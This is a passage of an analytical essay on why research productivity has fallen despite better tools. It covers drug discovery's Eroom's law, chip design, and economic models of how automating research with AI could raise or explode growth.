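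A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *against the burden of knowledge*, compares research to a car that uses more and more fuel to keep up the same speed. The cause could be a hill, a rough road or a worn engine. Similarly, scientific institutions may waste the additional money they receive, or ideas may meet more obstacles on the way to becoming products. The post acknowledges that it shows only that something is getting harder, not what.

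Jones does not think the burden must rise forever. A new theory can replace many separate facts, so that the next generation has less to learn, and better teaching could pass on knowledge faster. But he expects physiology to limit how fast people can learn. In Amdahl's terms, learning is a bottleneck. A student can now get a paper in seconds instead of a week, but still needs an afternoon to understand it.

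### A faster search with a poor test

Drug discovery is the clearest example of faster tools failing to produce more results. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises a 2012 paper in which Scannell and his colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. After inflation, that is a roughly hundredfold fall over six decades. They called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. The paper also listed some improvements in drug companies' tools.

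| Task | Improvement | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making drug-like molecules | About 800 times as many per chemist each year | 1980s and 1990s |
| Sequencing DNA | More than a billion times as fast | Since the 1970s |
| Working out a protein's structure with X-rays | At most a thousandth of the labour | About 50 years |
| Testing a collection of compounds against a protein | A tenth of the cost | Since the mid-1990s |

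The hundredfold figure overstates the fall in research productivity as Bloom and his colleagues define it, because it adjusts for inflation but not for growth in researchers' wages. If those wages had risen 1.5% a year faster than prices, they would have more than doubled in real terms over 60 years, and the fall per effective researcher would be about 40-fold. Bloom and his colleagues found an 11-fold fall between 1970 and 2007. The contrast with the table is enormous on any of these figures.

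Most of the money spent on developing drugs goes to steps that did not become faster. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that only about 10% of the candidates that enter human trials win approval, and that failed candidates account for about 75% of the cost of developing drugs. A laboratory that examines ten times as many molecules will save little if the ones it chooses still fail in patients just as often.

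Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model of this problem, in which drug candidates pass through a series of filters. Each filter lets through some of the candidates that would eventually win approval and some that would not. The ratio of good candidates to bad changes at each filter:

new ratio = old ratio × (share of good candidates passed ÷ share of bad candidates passed).

Suppose there are 10,000 bad candidates for every good one, and each of three filters passes half of the good ones and a twentieth of the bad. Each filter improves the ratio tenfold, so after all three, ten bad candidates remain for every good one. If each filter instead passed a tenth of the bad candidates, 80 would remain for every good one, because small differences in accuracy compound from one filter to the next.

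The accuracy of a filter depends on what Scannell and Bosley call predictive validity, the correlation between how candidates score on a test and how they would do in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Speed matters because a laboratory that works faster can test more candidates and so be more selective.

If only one candidate in 100,000 would work, and a laboratory uses a test with a correlation of 0.4 to select the best one in 10,000, the model's equations imply that about one in 550 of the selected candidates would work. Testing ten times as many and selecting the best one in 100,000 improves this to about one in 280. Keeping the original speed but using a test with a correlation of 0.5 improves it to about one in 220. Scannell and Bosley found that, across much of the range they examined, a gain of 0.1 in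 the correlation was worth more than a tenfold gain in speed, and in some cases could offset a hundredfold change in speed. When the correlation is close to zero, testing more candidates makes almost no difference.

A laboratory also can't easily make up for a poor test by adding more like it. In an easier search, where one candidate in ten was good, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 to patients' results required 14 candidates for each success. Three successive tests, each with a correlation of 0.6 to patients' results and to one another, required 70. A second test can even lower the success rate if it largely agrees with the first but predicts patients' results poorly.

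Scannell and Bosley suggest that the long decline occurred because the tests in use became less accurate on average. Good tests lead to good drugs, which remove the reason for using the tests again. For instance, experiments on infected animals identified antibiotics that worked in people. When the patents expired, those antibiotics became cheap, and companies had little reason to look for others. Research moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the laboratory tests are poor and so have not led to a cure that would make them unnecessary. Scannell adds in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that off-patent drugs rose from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90%.

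In the 1950s and 1960s doctors also tried many more compounds directly on patients. This was slow and often unethical, but the results predicted very well how other patients would respond.

Scannell and Bosley call their account of the decline a hypothesis, and they do not measure how the accuracy of tests changed. They admit that researchers would often regard a difference of 0.1 in a correlation as small or even unknowable, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Their argument also overlaps with the idea that easy discoveries come first, since diseases with good tests are easy problems. But they explain what made those problems easy, and the remedy they propose is a better test, which a company could try to develop.

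Companies have had weak reasons to develop better ways of testing molecules. Scannell notes that a new molecule can earn a strong patent, whereas a new test soon helps competitors as well. Once a company has shown in patients that a biological mechanism works, its rivals can use it without having paid for the test that led to it. In 2018, about 1,500 potential cancer drugs were in human trials, and companies had chosen them using laboratory tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. Writing before the latest AI systems, Scannell expected AI to help mainly with chemistry, where progress was already easiest.

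The trend changed around 2010. According to Scannell, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved between 20 and 30 new drugs a year until then, and the number has since roughly doubled. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* uses two surveys, in which the industry's research spending grew by 26% and 28% after inflation between 2008 and 2019. If approvals doubled over the same years, approvals per dollar rose about 1.6-fold, which reverses only a little of the earlier fall. The average new drug also has fewer eligible patients than before, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases.

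Scannell and Bosley's model could explain this recovery. Many of the new drugs treat rare diseases or types of cancer with a simple genetic cause. Genetic methods let researchers match a laboratory test to the patients who have that cause, so the test better predicts how they will respond. Sequencing seems to have helped much more by improving the test than it did earlier, when it only supplied more candidates.

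Eroom's law counts only the drug industry's spending, so it measures how well companies turn their own money into drugs. Companies get much of the underlying science free because the public pays for it. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* (Galkina Cleary, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) examined 356 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2019 and found that the US National Institutes of Health had spent at least as much as the industry on the research behind them, when both costs were calculated in the same way.

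### Waiting for the factory to change

Perhaps people have judged computers too early. In 1987 Robert Solow, whose method economists use to calculate total factor productivity, wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American companies had been buying computers for more than thirty years, but productivity had grown slowly since the early 1970s.

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David replied with a comparison to electric motors. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. It took about two more decades for the figure to reach half. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. At first, owners who bought electric motors often used them to turn the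 same shafts. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and build lighter, single-story factories. David calculated that the spread of motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

This fits Engelbart's view that people can take generations to discover the new methods a technology makes possible. A laboratory that bought a computer in 1965 and used it only as a fast adding machine was like a factory that replaced its steam engine with a single electric motor.

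US productivity growth then rose, much as David's comparison suggested it might. Output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, and by nearly 3% a year over the next decade. In 2000 the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to the production and use of information technology. After about 2004 growth fell back to roughly its earlier rate, so the recovery, if it was the delayed benefit of the computer, lasted about ten years.

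The argument that most of the benefit is still to come becomes weaker with time. American factories needed about 40 years to go from the first power stations to the boom of the 1920s, and more than 70 years have passed since companies first bought electronic computers. Personal computers and the internet may have started a new delay, but if every new machine can do that, the argument can explain any disappointing result.

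Solow's puzzle is also easier to solve than the decline in research productivity. A late rise in output per worker would solve it, but research productivity recovers only if growth rises faster than the number of effective researchers, and in the 1990s it rose only slightly faster. Computer networks also did not take decades to affect research, since universities began to write more joint papers in the year after they joined BITNET.

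### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation implies something different about how researchers would spend their time and where productivity would recover.

| Explanation | Change in researchers' work | Where research productivity should recover |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck tasks | More time on the tasks that the tool does not speed up | Where a new tool takes over those tasks |
| Easy discoveries come first | More attempts for each success, even by fully trained people | In newly opened subjects |
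| Burden of knowledge | Longer study, narrower expertise and larger teams | In young subjects, or after a theory simplifies an old one |
| Faster search with a poor test | More candidates tested, with as many failures later | Where tests predict the final result well |
| Delay | More time spent learning and reorganising | Among early adopters first, then everywhere |

A new subject should be productive whether the old ones suffer from scarce ideas or from too much to learn, so a burst of discoveries there would not distinguish between these explanations. Statistics for whole economies cannot do so either, because in Jones's model the burden of knowledge affects growth in the same way as a shrinking supply of ideas. He says the burden can be treated either as the reason the supply shrinks or as an additional effect. Comparing people who enter the same subject after different amounts of training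 would be more informative. A shorter course that teaches the same material should raise an inventor's lifetime output if the burden of knowledge is the main problem, but would only add a few years of unproductive research if easy ideas have run out.

Most researchers did not have computers before the 1960s, so slow or badly aimed computers cannot have caused the decline in research productivity before then. Harder problems, a growing burden of knowledge or some other pressure must have caused it. Bottlenecks, poor tests and delay better explain why computers did not reverse the decline once they arrived.

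Licklider recorded how he spent his time as a researcher. Similar records, taken before and after researchers adopt a tool, would show how much of their work the tool did not affect.

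## When improvements compound: the condition and the test case of chips

Better tools raise research productivity and harder problems lower it, so whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. An idea production function expresses this as a condition on a few numbers. Computer chips are a good test case because engineers use each generation of computers to design the next generation of chips.

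### How strong the tools must be

With an exponent added for duplicated work, the equation for research that gets harder becomes

growth rate of technology = θ × L^λ × A^(−β).

A is again the level of the technology and β the diminishing-returns exponent. L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the technology's initial growth rate. The new exponent is λ. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth, and if λ is 0.75, it multiplies growth by about 1.7.

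Now suppose that the technology also helps the people who improve it, so that each researcher does the work of A^τ researchers. With a τ of 0.5, a fourfold improvement in the technology doubles what each of them can do. The effective workforce becomes L × A^τ, and since λ applies to all of it,

growth rate of technology = θ × L^λ × A^(−(β − λτ)).

If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth fades when λτ is below β, holds steady when the two are equal, and accelerates when λτ is above β.

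If λ is 0.75, β is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, then λτ is 0.3, and each doubling of the technology lowers its growth rate by about 13%. If τ is 0.8 instead, then λτ is 0.6, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%. In that case the same people improve the technology faster every year, and the formula gives infinite growth on a definite date, though a real technology would reach some limit first.

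The condition resembles a feedback gain k above 1, because it is met when one round's percentage gain exceeds the last. But the earlier arithmetic for k assumed that nobody added anything after the first improvement, so the gains ran out when k was below 1. In this equation the researchers keep working, so the technology continues to improve even below the threshold.

Economists can observe only the whole exponent, β − λτ, in historical data, not β and τ separately. Published estimates of β measure this difference, so they already include the help of tools. Subtracting something more because researchers have computers would count that help twice. From here on, β means the historical estimate unless the text says otherwise.

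### Designing computers with computers

In the early 1970s, engineers still drew much of a chip by hand. Software has since taken over most of the layout, placing the components and routing the wires between them. Yudkowsky noted that by 2013 the largest Core i7 processors had over two billion transistors. Placing one every second, day and night, would take an engineer more than 60 years.

Simulation programs calculate how signals will travel through a circuit, so if one would arrive too late, the engineer can move a wire before a factory makes the chip. Other programs check that the design does what it should, but trying every input can take too long. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers can receive 2⁶⁴ different pairs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take almost 600 years. Engineers therefore test the cases most likely to reveal errors and use programs that can prove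 some properties of a circuit without trying every input.

*The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2003) groups these programs with working methods, libraries of ready-made parts and models of the manufacturing process, and calls the whole set "design technology". This set is close to what Engelbart meant by augmentation, since it includes methods as well as machines. The roadmap was a joint plan for the world's chip industry, and more than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition (Kahng, 2002).

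Even so, the industry worried that designers were falling behind. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, recalls a 1997 warning from SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers, that manufacturing capability was rising by about 40% a year but design productivity by only about 20%. After ten years at those rates, manufacturing capability would be about 29 times as great but each designer only about six times as productive, so design teams would have to be almost five times as large to use all of that capability.

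Foster says that the industry never felt the effects of this gap. One way to avoid them is to design fewer transistors from scratch. A team can reuse a tested block of circuitry or fill part of the chip with memory, which repeats one small cell millions of times. In 2001, ITRS examined this mix of new logic, reused logic and memory. It assumed that design productivity would rise by 42% with each generation of manufacturing and called that insufficient, because designers would keep their freedom only if productivity doubled with each generation, as the number of transistors did.

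Design also remained slow and expensive. ITRS's *Design* (2001) reported that manufacturing took weeks and was fairly predictable in length, while design and verification took months or years and were much less predictable. The one-off cost of preparing to manufacture a chip had just reached a million dollars, while designing it cost tens of millions. Six years later, ITRS (2007) still described the cost of design as the greatest threat to the industry's plans. Nobody could have designed the chips of 2007 with the methods of 1971, but one would expect design to stay slow and expensive if people used their more powerful tools to attempt harder designs.

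These figures leave out research on manufacturing, which a test of the whole loop has to count. Design software arranges transistors, but how many fit on a chip depends mainly on how small a factory can make them. Making them smaller takes research in optics, chemistry and materials, which computers also assist.

### Eighteen times the effort

Bloom and colleagues made such a count for 1971 to 2014, combining the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of equipment for chip factories. Research effort, measured in effective researchers, rose 18-fold. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout, growing about 35% a year. Because that growth rate held steady while effort rose, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.

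The figure of 18 depends on which research counts as semiconductor research. Intel began by making little besides chips, but by 2010 only 8% of its patents were in semiconductors. In the narrow versions below, the economists counted a share of each company's research spending equal to the share of its patents that were in semiconductors. In the broad version, they counted all the research spending of specialised chip companies and used patents only to divide up the budgets of conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. In some versions, they also halved the spending of conglomerates and of newer firms that made memory or chips for televisions and cars. The last column gives β for each version, calculated as explained below.

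| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | β |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 0.19 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 0.14 |
| Narrow, some companies halved | 11-fold | 0.16 |
| Broad, some companies halved | 26-fold | 0.22 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 0.39 |
| Intel and AMD only, narrow | 352-fold | 0.39 |

The figures for Intel mostly reflect its growth from a small company into a very large one. In 1971 it accounted for just 0.4% of the economists' estimate of the industry's research spending. The main figure could have a similar error if the economists missed other early companies, because research effort would then appear to rise too fast. They tried to prevent this by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild.

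The estimate of an 18-fold fall in research productivity may also be too low, because Bloom and colleagues assumed constant growth of 35% a year instead of measuring each year's growth. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* reports that from 2008 density no longer doubled with each generation of manufacturing. If the growth rate had halved by 2014, research productivity would have fallen 36-fold.

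With steady growth and a λ of 1, β is the growth of research effort divided by the growth of the technology. Over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014,

β = ln 18 ÷ (0.35 × 43) = 2.89 ÷ 15.05 ≈ 0.19.

Both totals are in logarithms. The result agrees with Bloom and colleagues' figure of 0.2 and is far below the 3.4 for the whole economy and the 7.2 for corn on the narrow count. Chips have the lowest value of any product they studied except cotton on its wider count, where research productivity rose.

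Chips have a low β, even though the industry's research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year, because chips also improved enormously in that time. Each doubling of density lowered research productivity by only about 12%. With a β of 3.4, a doubling of technology would lower it by about 90%. The economists suggest that research productivity fell so fast in chips because the industry kept expanding its research. Better chips had so many uses that companies found the extra research worth funding.

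### One exponent, two conclusions

With human designers, the loop in chips stayed below the threshold. The 0.19 is above zero even though it already includes the help of every simulator and layout program. Progress by a fixed number of researchers would therefore have kept slowing in percentage terms, however good their computers became.

As a rough estimate from the equation, if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the growth of chip density would have halved after about 15 years and fallen to about 9% a year by 2014. Chips would still have become about 1,200 times as dense, but the growth that Bloom and colleagues assumed made them more than three million times as dense, and most of that difference depended on hiring.

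Sales did create a feedback, because better chips sold well and the companies spent some of the revenue on more research. Research effort rose by about 6.7% a year while chips improved by 35% a year, so each 1% improvement in chips came with about 0.19% more effort. This increase was just enough to keep growth steady. People take decades to raise and train, and they can choose other careers, so no industry could have expanded its human workforce by 35% a year for long. At that rate, an industry with 1,000 researchers in 1971 would have had more than three billion by 2014.

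Now suppose that programs could do all the work of chip researchers. If a new chip can do twice as many calculations as the old one for the same price, the same budget runs twice as many of these machine workers. L then rises in proportion to A, so

growth rate of technology = θ × A^(λ − β).

Growth accelerates if λ is above β, which is 0.19 for chips. If λ were below 0.19, doubling the number of researchers would raise growth by less than 14%, which is lower than economists usually assume. The condition is even easier to meet than this suggests, because the estimate of 0.19 assumed a λ of 1. With a λ of 0.75, the same data give a β of only 0.14. In either case, the condition depends on how fast chips improved relative to the growth of research effort, and they improved about five times as fast. Forethought applies the same comparison to AI software.

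The table uses a β of 0.19, a λ of 1 and an initial growth rate of 35% a year.

| Doubling of chip density | Fixed workforce | Workforce growing 6.7% a year | Workforce in proportion to density |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| Second | 29 months | 24 months | 10 months |
| Third | 33 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 38 months | 24 months | 3 months |

In the last column the times shrink so quickly that all further doublings would be complete less than four years from the start. This follows from the formula and is not a forecast, but it shows how little we can infer from the past slowdown in research productivity about a workforce that grows with what it produces. With a β of 3.4, however, growth would still fade even if the number of researchers in the whole economy rose in proportion to technology, because proportional growth corresponds to a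 value of 1, well below 3.4.

### What the calculation for machines assumes

The calculation assumes that better tools would keep helping machine workers as they helped people. From 1971 to 2014, the computing power available to each human designer grew enormously. If the number of machine workers doubles whenever computing power does, the computing power per worker stays the same, and the part of the benefit that came from increasing it stops growing.

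The figures on design productivity suggest how much this matters. If design productivity rose by 20% a year because chips improved by 40%, τ would be about 0.54. That is probably too high, since reused circuits and better programs must account for some of the gain. Adding this τ back to 0.19 gives an exponent of 0.73 without the growing help of tools. Growth would still accelerate because the exponent is below 1, but the margin is much smaller. With a λ of 0.75 and the same τ, the corrected exponent is about 0.55, which leaves a margin of 0.2.

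Factories are a more obvious obstacle. A better design cannot run additional workers until somebody manufactures and installs the chips. If each doubling required a year to build and equip a factory, no doubling could take less than a year, however fast the research went. Research on new materials also needs experiments, which take time to run. Bloom and colleagues counted research spending, which leaves out most of the capital needed to mass-produce chips.

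The programs would also have to take over every part of the work. If people still had to approve each design or repair each machine in the factory, the number of people would be a bottleneck for the rest of the work. And the exponent β would have to stay low. Some parts of a transistor are approaching the size of atoms, so further doublings could be much harder than a β of 0.19 implies. Density has failed to double on schedule since 2008, which is an early sign of this.

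Better chips may also supply more workers without making any of them faster. According to Yudkowsky, the speed at which a processor carries out successive steps stopped following its old trend in 2004, while the number of transistors kept growing. A chip with twice the transistors can run two programs at once. How much this helps depends on how well the programs can divide the work, which λ measures.

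Two of Yudkowsky's observations suggest that λ is well below 1 for people. Research cost Intel only about 17% of its sales, so the company could have doubled its research staff to try to get each generation of chips in half the time, but it did not. Yudkowsky infers that many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, pointed out that Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. The second observation is in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where Yudkowsky recalls that Garry Kasparov once won a single game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves on an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. The game is a good reason not to assume that a thousand workers achieve a thousand times as much as one, although one game proves little, and programs that could share their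 thoughts directly might coordinate better than people on a forum.

### Yudkowsky's reading of Moore's law

Yudkowsky had considered chips designed by machines long before Bloom and colleagues published their figures. In 2001 he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law that showed computers reaching the power of one human brain and then of a billion, on the same steady trend. He asked why the trend should stay the same once such powerful minds were doing the research. Kurzweil replied that those minds were what would keep Moore's law going.

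Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect backwards. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so the pace should depend on the engineers rather than the passage of time. He illustrated this with a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose researchers who work at a constant speed take 18 months to double computing speed. If the researchers themselves run on computers, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He did not believe the numbers, or even that the curve would have this shape for long, but he did believe that research would go substantially faster if researchers could use its results to speed up their own thinking.

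He imagined minds a million times as fast as a person's. In about 21 hours they would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. It would be odd to predict that they would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of chips.

His naive calculation leaves out rising difficulty. The last column of the table includes it, with a β of 0.19, and the doublings add up to about 42 months. The two results are so close partly by coincidence, since the table starts from a slower rate of growth. But the comparison shows that the difficulty measured in the past would hardly slow such a process.

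Yudkowsky also anticipated the reply that chips might become harder to improve just as fast as the researchers improved. He argued that if difficulty had always risen that steeply, human engineers could not have achieved exponential growth. As stated, the argument fails, because people can achieve exponential growth at any β if their number grows fast enough, as it has in the economy as a whole, where β is about 3. For chips, though, a β of 1 would have required research effort to grow by 35% a year, and it grew by less than 7%. So his conclusion holds for chips, but it needs the figures on research effort to support it. He had himself noted elsewhere that Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but more slowly than the power of its processors.

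Hanson preferred to extrapolate from measured trends. He predicted from earlier changes, such as the adoption of farming, that the world economy might come to double in a month to a year. He was wary of quantities that nobody observes directly, such as difficulty and knowledge, because new abstractions are easy to invent and hard to check. Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. In the 1970s, economists found that the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment shifted once governments tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. A trend is safe to extrapolate only while its causes stay the same, and replacing human engineers would change the main cause of Moore's law.

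Both men had a point. An exponent such as β is the kind of abstraction Hanson distrusted, but researchers can estimate it from spending and transistor counts. The estimate still describes only the conditions under which they measured it. The steadiness of Moore's law may also have been partly a choice. Kahng lists a tension between "requirement" and "prediction" in the industry's roadmap, and Yudkowsky suggested that Intel might have adjusted its spending to meet the expected schedule. If so, the smooth curve could hide difficulty that rose unevenly.

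By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to matter much to an intelligence explosion. He thought better algorithms would bring larger returns than better chips. He also expected an AI system to spread to existing computers first, and to turn to a factory for new ones only after it ran out of alternatives, because a factory was such a slow investment. So chips show how to test the condition, but something other than chips may meet it first.

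### Is science already a self-improving system?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that recursive self-improvement is common and does not lead to explosive growth. He considered science the closest existing system to a self-improving AI, because scientists use its results to do more science. The number of people and computers doing science has grown exponentially, yet in his judgement physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, and mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920. He concluded that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions always hold such systems to roughly linear progress.

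His definition of self-improvement is broad, but others use a similar one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term whether people do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and even when the gains quickly die out.

Five years earlier, Chollet (2012) had proposed a mechanism in *The Singularity is not coming*. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, and each chose the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they could make with a fixed amount of effort. On average, the first researcher collected 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. He took this to show that discoveries lose value exponentially, so that exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress.

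The simulation does not quite support an exponential decline, in which each researcher would collect the same fraction of what the previous one collected. The second researcher collected 39% as much as the first, and the third collected 79% as much as the second. Some decline was inevitable because the field contained a fixed number of discoveries and the first researchers took the best.

Chollet then described an AI system that makes discoveries about intelligence and becomes faster in proportion to their total value. If each discovery is worth half as much as the last, the total approaches twice the value of the first. The system's speed therefore approaches a limit while its discoveries keep getting smaller, and progress slows toward zero. This result, too, depends on the starting assumption, because the total need not have a limit if the value of discoveries falls more slowly. Chollet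 accepted that progress could be exponential at first if there were many large discoveries to make, and he asked readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

Chips are a difficult case for his general claim. Exponentially growing research produced exponentially growing density, so improving chips cannot have become harder as steeply as he supposed. He could reply that density is the wrong measure, and that users gained roughly the same amount from each doubling. Progress in chips is linear if one counts doublings, as it is in chess if one counts rating points. Physics and mathematics have no agreed unit of progress, so his comparison of two half-centuries is a matter of opinion, though many scientists might share it.

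In his reply, Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had advanced linearly, but he blamed this on bureaucracies getting in their own way, a problem he would not expect within a single unified agent. He also mentioned the burden of knowledge, which programs could escape because they can be copied. Both explanations are conjectures that he did not test.

Yudkowsky rejected Chollet's claim that no complex real system grows exponentially, because the output of the world economy has done so. This refutes the claim as worded, but it does not show that the economy has passed the threshold, since the number of people also grew. Yudkowsky also objected that self-improving loops differ greatly in speed. A nuclear bomb and an investment portfolio both contain positive feedback, but experience with one is a poor guide to the other.

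Chollet's evidence comes from science done by people. Better science did not increase the number of scientists in proportion, so we would expect slow progress even in a technology with a β as low as that of chips. To rule out an explosion, he would need to show that β would exceed λ when the research itself produces the researchers. He comes closest to this when he says that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If that were right, adding machine researchers would change very little.

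Yudkowsky found this startling. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast but have no faster computers for their experiments, and guessed that progress might become 50 times as fast. He thought that making computers a thousand times as fast without speeding up the researchers would make progress at most five times as fast. If progress scales as a power of speed, his guesses imply exponents of about 0.57 for faster thinking and at most 0.23 for faster computers. If these guesses are roughly right, giving human researchers better tools has a very different effect from making the researchers themselves faster. The history of computing provides evidence only about better tools.

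## AI systems that do research tasks themselves

Earlier computers took over calculation and left people to decide what to calculate. Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to choose the matrix and the hypothesis to test. Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

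Recent AI systems also do some of the research work that earlier computers left to people. They write and correct programs, run experiments and suggest what to try next. If research still needs a person for one essential step, AI may repeat the pattern of the computing era with more of the work automated. If research no longer needs people at all, the supply of researchers could grow as fast as the supply of machines, which has never happened.

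### Automating research one task at a time

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones (who studied the burden of knowledge) and Charles Jones modelled this process in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Their model divides research into many tasks, each performed by either people or machines. They wrote that machines had already taken over many of these tasks, such as typing papers, fetching material from libraries, analysing data and sequencing genomes.

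The effect of automating some research tasks depends heavily on how well doing more of them can make up for a shortage of others, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At 0, research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. At any value below 1, unlimited amounts of some tasks still produce only a limited amount of research. Above 1, the abundant tasks can replace the scarce ones. Aghion and his colleagues assume a value below 1, partly because with a higher value, accumulating machines could make growth explode even without further automation.

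Suppose 100 researchers share 100 tasks in fixed proportions, and machines take over 20 of them. The same people then have 80 tasks to cover, so the team does 25% more research. This one-time gain leaves technology more advanced than it would have been, but does not change its long-run growth rate.

The outcome is different if automation continues. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year, about 49 are left after 35 years, with two people on each. Research effort has doubled without any hiring, and it keeps growing by 2% a year. In the long run,

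growth of technology = (growth in researchers + growth from automation) ÷ β.

With a β of about 3, roughly the value for the US economy, automation at this pace would by itself sustain growth of about 0.7% a year. AI could therefore raise the growth rate permanently without causing explosive growth.

Once machines do every task, research effort depends on the number of machines, which better technology increases. If only research is automated in this way, growth accelerates when β is below 1, much as in the calculation for chips. Aghion and his colleagues also show that growth can explode before automation is complete if the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, in some cases when machines do only half the tasks. (On his copy of the chapter, Charles Jones has marked one step of that proof as wrong and credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one.)

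AI would not remove every cause of falling research productivity. A machine that can absorb far more existing knowledge than a person can might escape the burden of knowledge. But if the easy discoveries are gone, better researchers would still face the harder ones. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where AI may improve the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond". Physical limits would also remain. Computers became about 100 billion times as fast after the Second World War, but power stations improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much more power stations can improve. Aghion and colleagues treat Moore's law as a possible warning, because economic growth did not accelerate as computers got faster.

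Another objection is that automation could weaken the incentive to innovate. Suppose each innovation needs one step by a machine and then one by a person. If the machine's step becomes almost instantaneous, a newer product may replace each innovation before it earns any money. People would then have little reason to do their step, and growth could slow.

### The pace of the slowest tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to quantify such a model. They call bottleneck tasks "weak links" and set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3. In their account, automating a task brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as machines improve faster than people.

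By one estimate, the share of tasks done by machines in American private business rose from 33% to 81% between 1950 and 2023. By the same analysis, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared if machines had improved just as fast but had done only the tasks they already did in 1950. This could help explain why faster computers did less for research than their speed suggests.

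The measurement is much weaker than the reasoning. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They also calculated what would happen if AI performed some fixed set of tasks with infinite productivity:

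output multiplies by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Here s is the share of those tasks in the economy and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with a σ of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. If cognitive labour is a third of the economy, using AI to make all of it infinitely productive would raise output by about 18% with a σ of 0.3, and more than triple it with a σ of 0.75.

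The 18% is calculated as if people who lose their tasks do nothing else. In Amdahl's formula they move to the remaining work, so removing a third of a team's work makes the team 1.5 times as fast. Laboratories can often move people this way, since a researcher who no longer has to write code can design experiments instead.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth accelerates when automation spreads over time and includes research, because more ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more ideas. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, US growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy comes to improve like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This explosion happens even though they assume a β of 3, because machines that do every task also produce more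 machines and more income to fund research.

In the slower scenario, the first 75 years look the same whether people always keep 3% of the tasks or eventually keep none. Modest growth during that time would therefore be very little evidence of which future was coming.

The main dispute is over when machines will take over the last tasks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner. The post quotes 13% for the faster scenario, but the March 2026 version has just under 10%, so the forecasts are still changing. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise traces most of their disagreement to how seriously they take weak links.

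### The case for self-accelerating AI research

Weak links may matter less in AI research than in the rest of the economy, because so much AI research takes place on computers. An AI system can improve a training program without a new factory or a five-year clinical trial. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in 2025 that AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion by improving AI software, possibly without any new computers.

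In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating. They note that Eth and Davidson, like others, found that past progress in AI software would not have kept accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers. For it to do so, AI systems would have to add enough research effort of their own.

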